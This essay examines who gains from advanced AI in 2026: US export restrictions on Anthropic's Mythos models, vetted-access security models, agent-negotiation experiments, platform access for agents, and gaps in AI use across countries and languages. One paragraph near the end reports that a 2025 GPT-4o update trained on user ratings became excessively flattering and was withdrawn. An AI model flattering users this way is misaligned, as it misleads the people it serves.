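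The restrictions interrupted most people's access only briefly, but foreign organisations that had used Mythos seem to have waited much longer. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) noted that Canada's government had gained access only that month. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with Washington. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the website mythos.one, still listed the next version, Mythos 5.1, as off limits to non-American organisations in September, though a personal website is weak evidence. By November, Anthropic was inviting applications for Mythos 5.2 and mentioned no limit by country.

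The ban on foreigners also cut off Americans, but only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. That presumably gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If AI companies start checking passports, a government could cut off the rest of the world without inconveniencing its own voters, and such a ban might last much longer than 19 days.

### Models that companies keep for chosen customers

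Companies were already restricting models on their own before the government stepped in. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April 2026. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Project Glasswing is its programme for defending important software. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

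OpenAI vetted users of its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In April it began briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so that their governments could apply for access (Axios, *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). In July, Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners and published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

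| Model, 2026 | Who could use it | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos model, April–June | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Vetted users, with Five Eyes governments invited | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5, late June | More than 100 American institutions | US Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6, late June | About 20 companies | OpenAI, with government approval |
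| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Governments and trusted partners | Google |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic, by application |

In November, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so price does not separate Mythos users from the rest. The two share an underlying model and differ mainly where Fable's safeguards apply. On a test of scientific research, for example, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. A security team or a biologist might gain a great deal from using Mythos over Fable, while an accountant or a novelist would gain almost nothing.

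Vetted access is a different kind of favouritism from the subscription plans, because it gives customers abilities that nobody else can buy, rather than more of nearly everything, as OpenAI's $500 plan does. But the two can overlap. Google's later Fairwind programme offers advanced models to a trusted group that includes customers of its cloud business (Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*), so an organisation's choice of cloud provider may affect whether it gets in.

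### Does the head start help everyone else?

The security case for selective release is strong. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so if the people who maintain the software get early access, they can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, but Anthropic said that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

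People who never use the model can benefit too. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix Windows, a bank in Lagos that runs Windows becomes safer for free. Both want Windows to be secure, so Microsoft's gain doesn't hurt the bank.

But the bank also has its own software, perhaps a payments app that two million Nigerians use, and nobody with Mythos is checking that. Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect favours the largest companies. About 200 firms had access in early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such abilities, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. If customers start choosing suppliers by how secure they are, the early partners gain business as well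 as safety.

The size of that advantage depends on how long the head start lasts. Giving defenders a few months of early access could plausibly prevent a great deal of harm while being only slightly unfair to everyone else. But if the same few hundred organisations get each new model first, the unfairness accumulates. Early access may be harder to make fair in biology, because a laboratory that designs a drug first can patent it, whereas software companies share an interest in fixing common flaws.

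Anthropic has found a partial way around the conflict. Since August, companies on its Enterprise plans have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't talk to the model and so can't ask it for an attack. Anthropic was also working with security firms to put Mythos inside their products, and set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, which is often the work of volunteers. This reaches far more people than a list of partners, with less risk. Paying business customers still come first, and the Lagos bank would need an Enterprise plan or a supplier that had one.

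### Do firms or governments decide?

Until June 2026, companies mostly chose their own customers, but in April the White House opposed a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, according to AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026*, which cites Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. The June order went much further, using export-control law, which normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the mere use of a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented and legally uncertain.

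Officially, the system that followed is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to give the government models up to 30 days before release, but specified that this was not a licensing requirement. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating with the industry that, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), rests on no new legal authority. CNBC's sources said the government was now deciding which partners could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the White House insisted that participation was voluntary (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026).

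The Center for American Progress seems right to argue that OpenAI, when it agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic after it promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. He warned that the controls could return if it broke those promises (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A company facing such a threat has little reason to test whether the arrangement is really voluntary.

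The US government has also become a top user in the sense relevant to the platform scenario. It may pay less than some corporate customers, but it can shut the product down. Anthropic promised it early access to important new models, technical staff to help test them, and a significant amount of compute. In August the administration decided not to publish its rules for reviewing models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The list of trusted partners and the thresholds for review were also secret, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so an organisation left out could not easily find out why.

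In late 2026, companies seem to decide whom to serve, subject to a veto by the US government, which has used it most forcefully against foreigners. This could be an improvement for Americans, who can vote out a government but not Anthropic's board, although it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a secret list. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

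People elsewhere have no vote in either. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Governments close to Washington may do better by negotiating, as the Five Eyes did with OpenAI. Other governments would have to rely on the models the companies choose to sell them, or on open-weight models that are some months behind.

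## Whether a stronger AI agent gives its user an advantage over others

Using a second-rate AI agent to plan a holiday is slightly inconvenient, but using one to negotiate a salary could lose someone money every month for years. The view that platforms will favour top users depends on situations like salary negotiations being common and on better agents winning them. In experiments, better agents often win, though usually by a modest amount, and their advantage is less reliable when the two agents come from different companies.

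### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that people can be unequal in whether they can use an agent at all, how good their agents are, and how many they can run.

Even if an agent is on sale, a person may be unable to afford it, or it may work badly in their language. A model also needs software that connects it to websites, files and payment systems before it can act for anyone, and only a few companies make this software well. Free open-weight models therefore probably do less to equalise access to agents than access to chatbots.

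An agent's quality includes its reasoning, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition. For example, an aggressive agent may haggle well but be terrible at customer service. Sharp and colleagues think that reasoning and access to tools matter most for inequality. These two can change independently, so reasoning could become almost free while banks and shops still refused access to most people's agents.

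The number of agents matters because a person with 100 agents can try many approaches to a problem at once. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, especially if they differ from each other. Agents that are all alike tend to duplicate each other's work, so each extra agent adds less.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technology because they are delegates rather than tools. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but the accountant still has limited hours. Someone who can rent 1,000 agents is closer to an employer with a large staff. Agents can also compete directly, by bidding or negotiating against each other. A debt collector who would never pay a lawyer to pursue a $40 debt might use agents to pursue 10,000 of them. The debtors could also use agents to contest charges they would never have spent an afternoon disputing themselves.

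The rich already hire better lawyers and brokers than everyone else, so a world with unequal AI agents could still be fairer than the present. Even a mediocre agent may reduce a landlord's advantage over a tenant who would otherwise have no help, though by less than an excellent agent would.

### Anthropic's market for second-hand goods

*Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal.

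Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. This random assignment let Anthropic compare the models using the same people and goods. Only one market was real. It used Opus for every agent, and participants learned which market it was after completing a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth a total of slightly more than $4,000.

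| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is neutral | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

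The median item sold for $12, so each price difference was about a fifth of a typical price. People in the real market averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Haiku would cost someone about $14 on $58 of sales and $58 of purchases. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice what Haiku buyers overpaid for the same item, so it probably partly reflects which items sold. Anthropic warns that even the same-item estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

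The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, this could be chance or a real preference for Opus. People might also have been content because a couple of dollars on a second-hand lamp doesn't matter much. They would care more about the same percentage of a house price, but outside an experiment they couldn't see what a better agent would have got them, so they would have little reason to switch agents or complain.

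Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes another experiment, by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote the instructions for their negotiating agents. The results varied more than when humans negotiated with each other, which suggests that instructions do matter. If good instructions help, people who write clearly and know how to bargain will have an advantage even with identical models.

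The participants were volunteers at an AI company who traded with colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. One participant asked their agent to be nice. A firm dealing with strangers would have more reason to use every advantage, so the losses from a weak agent could be larger there.

### Who loses when agents haggle

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They negotiated only over price, so any saving for the buyer was an equal loss for the seller. The researchers compared pairs of agents on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

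| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen-14B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 (weak) | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B (weak) | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers. The figures understate the harm to sellers because they are shares of the price, not the profit. If a dealer pays $80 for something and a weak agent sells it for $86 instead of $100, the dealer's profit falls by 70%. Shoppers might therefore lose little by using a weak agent, while small merchants and freelancers could lose a lot. But the effects in Project Deal were roughly equal for buyers and sellers, and the average price in Zhu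 and colleagues' comparison was about $1.4 million, so property sales dominate its results.

The weaker models also made mistakes unrelated to their opponents' skill. Qwen-7B agreed to pay more than its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first affordable price, which worked against richer users. These agents got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did.

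A more recent experiment suggests that the advantage of a stronger model is less dependable. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand was. A well-chosen quantity increased their total profit, and the payment divided it between them.

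Between models from the same company, the stronger one got a larger share of the profit. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the profit. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer. Between companies, however, capability didn't reliably predict the split. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. The companies' models seem to bargain differently. Gemini opened with extreme demands, for example, and Alibaba's model tended to respond passively.

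A customer therefore can't count on getting the best deals by buying the most capable model. But this doesn't necessarily help ordinary people, because a large retailer can test several agents on thousands of negotiations before it chooses one, whereas someone selling a house may have only one negotiation to learn from. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers.

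How much delay hurt each side affected the division more than the choice of model did. In the OpenAI pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when delay hurt the buyer most to about 67% when it hurt the seller most. Liang and Xu point out that a user can tell an agent to bargain more patiently than the user feels. This is free, but a tenant who has to move out on Friday still has to accept an offer by then.

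Other research suggests that agents still bargain crudely. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and the results depended heavily on the opening offers. A platform that knows its customers' tastes may therefore not yet be able to exploit that knowledge through a negotiating agent. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that frontier models had persistent biases and that some models exploited others in simple bargaining games.

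Haggling skill also matters little if the agent can't complete the purchase. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in a test by Visa, shopping agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television. Gemini and Meta's Muse did best. For now, users may benefit more from an agent that is reliable than from one that haggles well.

### Bargaining and production

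Suppose a landlord would accept $900 a month for a flat and a tenant would pay up to $1,100. With equally good agents, they settle on $1,000. The landlord then buys a better agent and gets $1,040, so the tenant loses the $40 a month that the landlord gains. If the tenant buys the better agent too, the rent returns to $1,000 and both are paying for upgrades that cancel each other out. Each would pay up to $40 a month to avoid having the worse agent, so the AI company could collect up to $80 a month from them even though the flat is no better.

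When AI is used for production, by contrast, both sides can gain. If the landlord's agent schedules repairs and the tenant's agent teaches the tenant bookkeeping, neither is harmed by the other having a better model.

Many negotiations combine the two. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the best models achieved 98.9% of the possible total profit and the weakest group achieved 91.0%. If upgrading both sides' agents increased the total by that much, someone who began with half the profit could accept 46% of the larger total and be no worse off. But when GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2 instead of from another copy of itself, its share fell from 42% to 35% and the total did not change significantly, so the weaker model earned less.

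Production can also become a contest when people compete for the same customers. If one translator gets a better model and halves their prices, their clients benefit but other translators lose work. The clients' gains may be much larger than the translators' losses, so the hopeful view of AI can be right about the average person even if many people who compete with top users are worse off.

Unequal bargaining matters mainly for wages, rents, houses, cars, insurance claims and contracts between businesses, because shops post fixed prices and most shoppers don't haggle. These are a large part of most people's finances. Agents could also extend haggling to ordinary purchases by making it almost effortless.

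How long any advantage lasts depends partly on whether bargaining skill has a ceiling. Noughts and crosses has one, because any careful player can force a draw, whereas a stronger chess player nearly always beats a weaker one. If negotiating over a sofa has a similar ceiling, cheap agents will soon reach it and better ones will give their users no further advantage. Liang and Xu found one sign of such a ceiling when they let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, which made its negotiations quicker but did not change how the profit was divided. In a merger or a complicated lawsuit, a stronger agent would probably keep its advantage, as a stronger chess player does.

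### When AI helps weaker workers most

Some of the best evidence against a widening gap comes from ordinary workplaces. Sharp and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which AI narrowed the gap between workers by making less experienced staff more productive. A plausible reason is that AI teaches new employees things their experienced colleagues already know, such as how to answer a difficult question.

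The WhatsApp adviser that Otis and colleagues tested in Kenya had the opposite effect, helping only the firms that were already doing well. A business owner has to decide what to ask, judge whether the advice suits their shop, and find the money to act on it. Those abilities probably differ more among business owners than among employees who do the same narrow job under the same manager.

These studies are compatible with Project Deal because they measured who gained most when everyone used the same AI, whereas Anthropic gave the same people different AI. Suppose one worker completes 10 tasks a day and another completes 20, and the same assistant raises their output to 15 and 22. The faster worker's lead shrinks from 100% to 47%. If that worker then buys a better assistant and completes 30, the lead returns to 100%.

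Sharp and colleagues also doubt that levelling will continue once agents run whole projects with little human help. A worker's own skill would then matter less, and the number and quality of agents they could pay for would matter more. AI can make junior employees much more productive, but some evidence suggests that even now employers may not share the benefits with them. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of industries exposed to AI in which firms hired fewer junior staff, while senior employment held steady or grew.

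### Agents as a check on platforms

A user's agent could also weaken the platforms. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to compare prices across sites, cancel unwanted subscriptions and challenge unfair charges. Platforms profit from customers who find it too much trouble to leave. An agent that moves someone's orders, contacts and preferences to a rival in a few minutes would reduce what the platform can charge. Agents could also find thousands of users with the same complaint and help them leave together.

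Platforms can prevent much of this by keeping agents out. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order against the shopping agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. A US appeals court overturned the order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It held that, under anti-hacking law, the person using the agent was accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent as a tool. The court refused to reconsider in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

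The victory was narrow, since Comet runs on the user's own computer and an agent that connects from a company's servers might fare worse. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and expects future disputes to be mainly about contracts. In October Amazon was still blocking outside agents, while other retailers differed on how much to let them do, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

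Pattison and colleagues propose three rules. First, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. Second, agents should identify themselves, and platforms should disclose which agents they restrict. Third, platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and should use the least restrictive means that works. Protecting a platform's own agent from competition would not justify a restriction. In June 2026, US senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on access for AI agents, which Pattison and colleagues consider close to their proposals.

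Platforms have a reasonable financial objection to agents. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, and agents don't look at advertisements. The reply is that the law already lets people use ad blockers, and that agents could make tiny payments for the pages they read. Such payments might work for publishers, but users would then have to pay for services that advertising now funds. Poorer users could lose more from paying than they gain from better price comparisons.

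Who supplies the agent also matters. Pattison and colleagues, like Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar before them, worry about "platform agents" that serve the platform's interests instead of the user's. If people reach every shop through an agent from Google, Meta or OpenAI, the shops' power over them may shrink while the agent company's power grows. A user who can change agents without losing years of stored preferences would be much better protected.

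### A guaranteed baseline agent

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen should have access to a reasonably good agent as a matter of justice. The idea draws on the philosopher John Rawls's concept of primary goods, which are things people need whatever their goals in life, such as income and basic liberties. A government might supply the agents or subsidise private ones. An agent could help people find benefits they are entitled to and fill in the forms, which would be most valuable to those with the least time and money.

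Each method has problems. Governments have a mixed record with digital services, and relying on one private supplier could strengthen the company the policy was meant to restrain. A government's agent would also have a conflict of interest if it represented someone in a dispute with the tax office. Subsidies that people could spend on any approved agent would avoid some of these problems, but recipients would need to know which agents were good.

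A guaranteed agent could prevent the worst losses without being a frontier model. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. They recommend an automatic check that blocks such contracts, which would be cheap to add to a public agent.

A better baseline could also reduce bargaining losses, but not eliminate them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-3.5 with Qwen-14B cut a seller's loss against a strong buyer from 14% to about 7%. But if top users' agents improved as fast as the public one, the gap could persist. A baseline is therefore most useful for tasks such as claiming a benefit or learning a trade, where an agent only has to be good enough.

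Pattison and colleagues mention a proposal to certify agents' abilities so that agents deal only with others of similar strength. A landlord with an excellent agent would have no reason to agree to this unless the law required it. Certification would also be difficult, since Liang and Xu found that general capability did not reliably predict which company's agent would win. For some transactions, a single posted price for everyone would be simpler, because a better agent could not negotiate a different one.

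## Whether poorer countries are catching up and being heard

A guaranteed AI agent would do little for someone who is offline or whose language it handles badly. Poorer countries can also catch up in one respect while falling behind in another. For example, more of their people may use AI while it still works better for people elsewhere. Even people whom AI serves well may have no say in how it behaves.

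### The share of people who use AI

Microsoft's estimates cover 147 economies. Each estimate is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in a given period (Microsoft, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). The last row of the table comes from a summary of Microsoft's next quarterly report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The "Global North" is roughly the rich industrial countries, and the "Global South" is roughly everyone else.

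| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has widened every time. In the latest quarter, the South's share grew slightly faster than the North's (5.2% against 4.7%), so the ratio between them fell, but by so little that rounding could explain it. The ratio has barely moved in a year, which suggests that the two shares are growing at about the same rate, so poorer countries are not catching up.

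Poorer countries already have most of the world's AI users. Microsoft's figures imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South, and so do roughly two-thirds of AI users.

Much of the gap in AI use comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people online, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026. If the South had the North's internet access and 23% of its people online still used AI, its overall share would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, which would close nearly half the gap. That estimate is probably optimistic, since people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already connected.

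National income alone does not determine how widely a country's people use AI. South Africa ranked 46th in early 2026, with 23.1% of working-age people using AI, according to IT-Online. Japan, which is far richer, ranked 48th.

Microsoft's method for estimating AI use is weakest for people in poorer countries, who matter most to this question. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that the method starts from activity on more than a billion Windows devices and then adjusts for other devices. Many people in poor countries own a phone but no computer, so estimates of their use depend heavily on that adjustment. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that some countries with too little data are assigned a regional average, and that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran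 and parts of China. The estimates also leave out AI features inside other software. If that excludes Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, they may miss a lot of use in countries where WhatsApp is the main way to get online.

The share of people who use AI also cannot exceed 100%. Once nearly everyone in rich countries uses it, the gap in this measure can only shrink, even if gaps in everything else keep growing.

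### How much people use AI, and for what

Microsoft's data counts users, so someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. The Anthropic Economic Index is a closer measure of how much people use AI, because it counts conversations with Claude and classifies them by task. But it leaves out use of other products, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

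Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that people there use Claude as much as the average. Dataconomy (2025) reported that in September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.20. Anthropic found that India, where most people don't use Claude, still accounted for 5.8% of all use of Claude's consumer service in November 2025, more than any country except the United States.

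Anthropic also found that a country with 1% more income per person uses Claude about 0.7% more per person. Of the two imaginary countries with average incomes of $60,000 and $6,000, the richer would therefore use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) uses the company's own data to argue that this relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If Strauss is right, those countries have more room to increase their use before they get rich.

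People in different countries also use Claude for different things. Coding made up more than half of use in India and about a third worldwide, according to Anthropic's 2025 report. People in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a complete task, even after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, while people in high-use countries used it more for learning and back-and-forth work. This difference may just reflect who adopts AI first. India exports a lot of software, and its programmers have good reasons to delegate. But if the difference persists, users in richer countries may be learning more from AI.

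Claude's uses became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, and use spread to lower-paid work (Anthropic, 2026). This spread lowers the average value of a task without making anyone worse off. Anthropic values tasks by what American workers earn for them, so an hour of bookkeeping counts the same in Nairobi as in New York. We therefore cannot tell from the index whether Kenyans gain as much from that hour as Americans do.

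The best evidence that poorer countries are catching up came from ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. It also reported about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out people using ChatGPT through an employer's business plan, who probably do some of the most valuable work and live mostly in rich countries. As with incomes, the gap can also widen even when growth is faster among those who start from a low base.

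None of these sources measures what AI use is worth to people in each country, which matters most for inequality. An invented example shows how far that could diverge from the number of users:

| | Rich country, year 1 | Poor country, year 1 | Rich country, year 3 | Poor country, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 30% | 10% | 36% | 18% |
| Tasks per user each week | 10 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
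| Value of each task | $2 | $1 | $3 | $1 |
| Weekly value per working-age person | $6.00 | $0.50 | $27.00 | $1.80 |

The poor country catches up in users, as the share of people who use AI goes from three times as high in the rich country to twice as high. The poor country is also better off than before. But over two years, the value of AI per person in the rich country rises from 12 times that in the poor country to 15 times. This could easily happen if agents do most of the valuable work and only some people can afford to run many of them.

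### From using AI to gaining from it

In July 2026, a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2025 published its first assessment of AI, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report concluded that AI use in the Global South lagged far behind the North, and that this could reinforce existing inequalities. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, and the report represents their broad agreement rather than UN policy.

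The UN panel distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which means building AI into how people work. Access alone creates no economic value. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. The World Bank makes much the same argument about electricity, schools and other complements to AI in its *World Development Report 2026*.

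The panel thinks AI may narrow skill gaps among people doing the same task but widen gaps between firms, between countries, and between workers and owners of capital. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, whereas Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel suggests that institutions explain the difference, which is a reason to doubt that AI's effects on inequality are inevitable. However, the two studies may also have measured different things.

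Both countries are rich, and the panel admits that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places, large firms and formal jobs. Economists know least about street traders, small farmers and other informal workers, who make up most of the workforce in many poor countries.

Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in January 2024 that AI would probably worsen overall inequality in most scenarios. IMF staff estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Poor countries therefore faced less immediate disruption, but Georgieva pointed out that many lacked the infrastructure and skilled workers to benefit from AI.

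### What shapes a model's behaviour

A model that millions of Nigerians use every day may still reflect very little of what Nigerians know or want, partly because of how developers make it.

Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, so it learns most about whatever people have written about most. Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English. Developers now say less about their data, but newer models clearly learn from much more text in other languages.

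Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. For an early version of this method, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Even a perfectly representative group of raters could leave a minority with almost nothing. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. In the standard method, training ideally changes the odds that the model gives A like this:

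odds after = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here β controls how close the model stays to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller β lets it change more. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. If β is 1, it will give A 70% of the time, like the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become about 4,800 to 1, and the other 30% will almost never see the answer they prefer. Real training is messier, but this is one reason models can be much more uniform than people.

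Ordinary users influence models too, mostly without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the ratings might have weakened other signals that had limited flattery. The users who gave ratings had helped change a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted a flattering chatbot.

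Companies write rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and train their models to follow them. This training can override much of what a model learned earlier. The rules are the easiest part of the process for outsiders to read and argue about, so most attempts at public input concern them.

### How well models work in different languages

The gap between AI models' performance in English and in another language can close quickly, as it has for Japanese. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, GPT-3.5 answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. GPT-4o scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese, according to Microsoft. The share of Japanese people using AI grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft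 attributes part of this growth to the models' better Japanese. New government policies and general improvements in the models may also have helped.

But Japan has more than 120 million people, most of them well off by world standards, so AI companies had a strong financial reason to improve their models' Japanese. Yoruba's tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria, have much less money to spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results on professional translations of the same knowledge test, which has about 14,000 questions. GPT-5's reasoning model scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, so it was wrong about twice as often in Yoruba.

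The gaps were larger when researchers tested more models on harder questions. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan et al., 2025) put the same 11,829 questions to 36 models in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24 percentage points between languages. Current models are newer than these results and have probably narrowed the gaps.

Translated tests also overstate how useful the models are. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024) reports that 28% of the questions in the original knowledge test required culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that depended on geography, 85% were about North America or Europe. A model could do well on the Yoruba version by answering questions about American law correctly, and still be useless to someone with a land dispute in Ibadan.

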